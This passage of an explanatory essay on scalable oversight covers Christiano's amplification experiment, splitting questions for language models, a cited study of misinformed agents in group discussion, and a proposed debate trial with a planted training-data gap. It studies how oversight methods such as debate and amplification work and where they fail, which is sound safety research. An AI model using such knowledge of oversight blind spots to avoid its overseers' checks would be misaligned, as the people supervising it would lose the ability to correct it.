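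Such problems split easily into smaller ones. To follow a rule for 64 steps, one can ask where the number is after 32 steps and then ask the same question again from there. The researchers wrote a program to do this splitting in place of a human, and trained one network to imitate the program's choices. That network then stood in for the human while a second network learned by amplification to answer whole questions, without being given any correct answers from outside.

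The second network learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. These results support the central idea that a model can learn to solve problems its teacher can only break into parts.

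The experiment leaves out most of the difficulty of oversight. Christiano and colleagues point out that it provides no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real problems. The model also had every relevant fact, and no copy withheld anything from the others, so the experiment tested neither withheld knowledge nor a shared blind spot. Finally, the network learned by imitation, whereas Christiano's later planner would learn from rewards.

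Researchers have since applied decomposition to language. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists work on summarising long texts piece by piece and on splitting questions so that a model's stated reasoning matches its answer more faithfully. It describes which tasks can usefully be split, and how to keep the aim of oversight intact when they are, as open questions. A plan for a hospital may not split the way a route through a network does, because whether one part is a good idea can depend on all the others.

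### A planted gap

None of these trials used debaters with a known gap in their training data. In hidden-text trials, both debaters have the decisive facts. In trials on mathematics or programming, both debaters probably make some of the same errors, but the researchers don't know which come from shared data.

The nearest substitute is to mislead some participants deliberately, as in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). When one member of a group was misinformed, discussion was never significantly better than a vote among members with the same information, and on ethical questions it was worse. Discussion beat voting only when most members were misinformed. On one set of questions, one correctly informed member gave the group 48% to 81% of the benefit of three, while one misinformed member did only 25% to 28% of the damage of three. So a fact known to one participant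 can spread, which is encouraging for adding a supervisor with different data. But a model given a false claim can still compare it with what it has learned, which a model that never saw a summer run of the heat pump can't do for claims about summer runs.

Researchers could plant such a gap by training two groups of models that differ only in whether their data include the summer runs. They could then stage debates before a judge who knows nothing about heat pumps, pairing two models with the gap, two without it, and one of each. Questions about January would show whether the models were otherwise equally good debaters. Questions about July would show whether two models with the gap ever do better than one, and whether a single informed debater can convince the judge. Researchers could also use the same models in a trial of amplification to see how often the person splitting the question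 thinks to ask which months the machine has run in.
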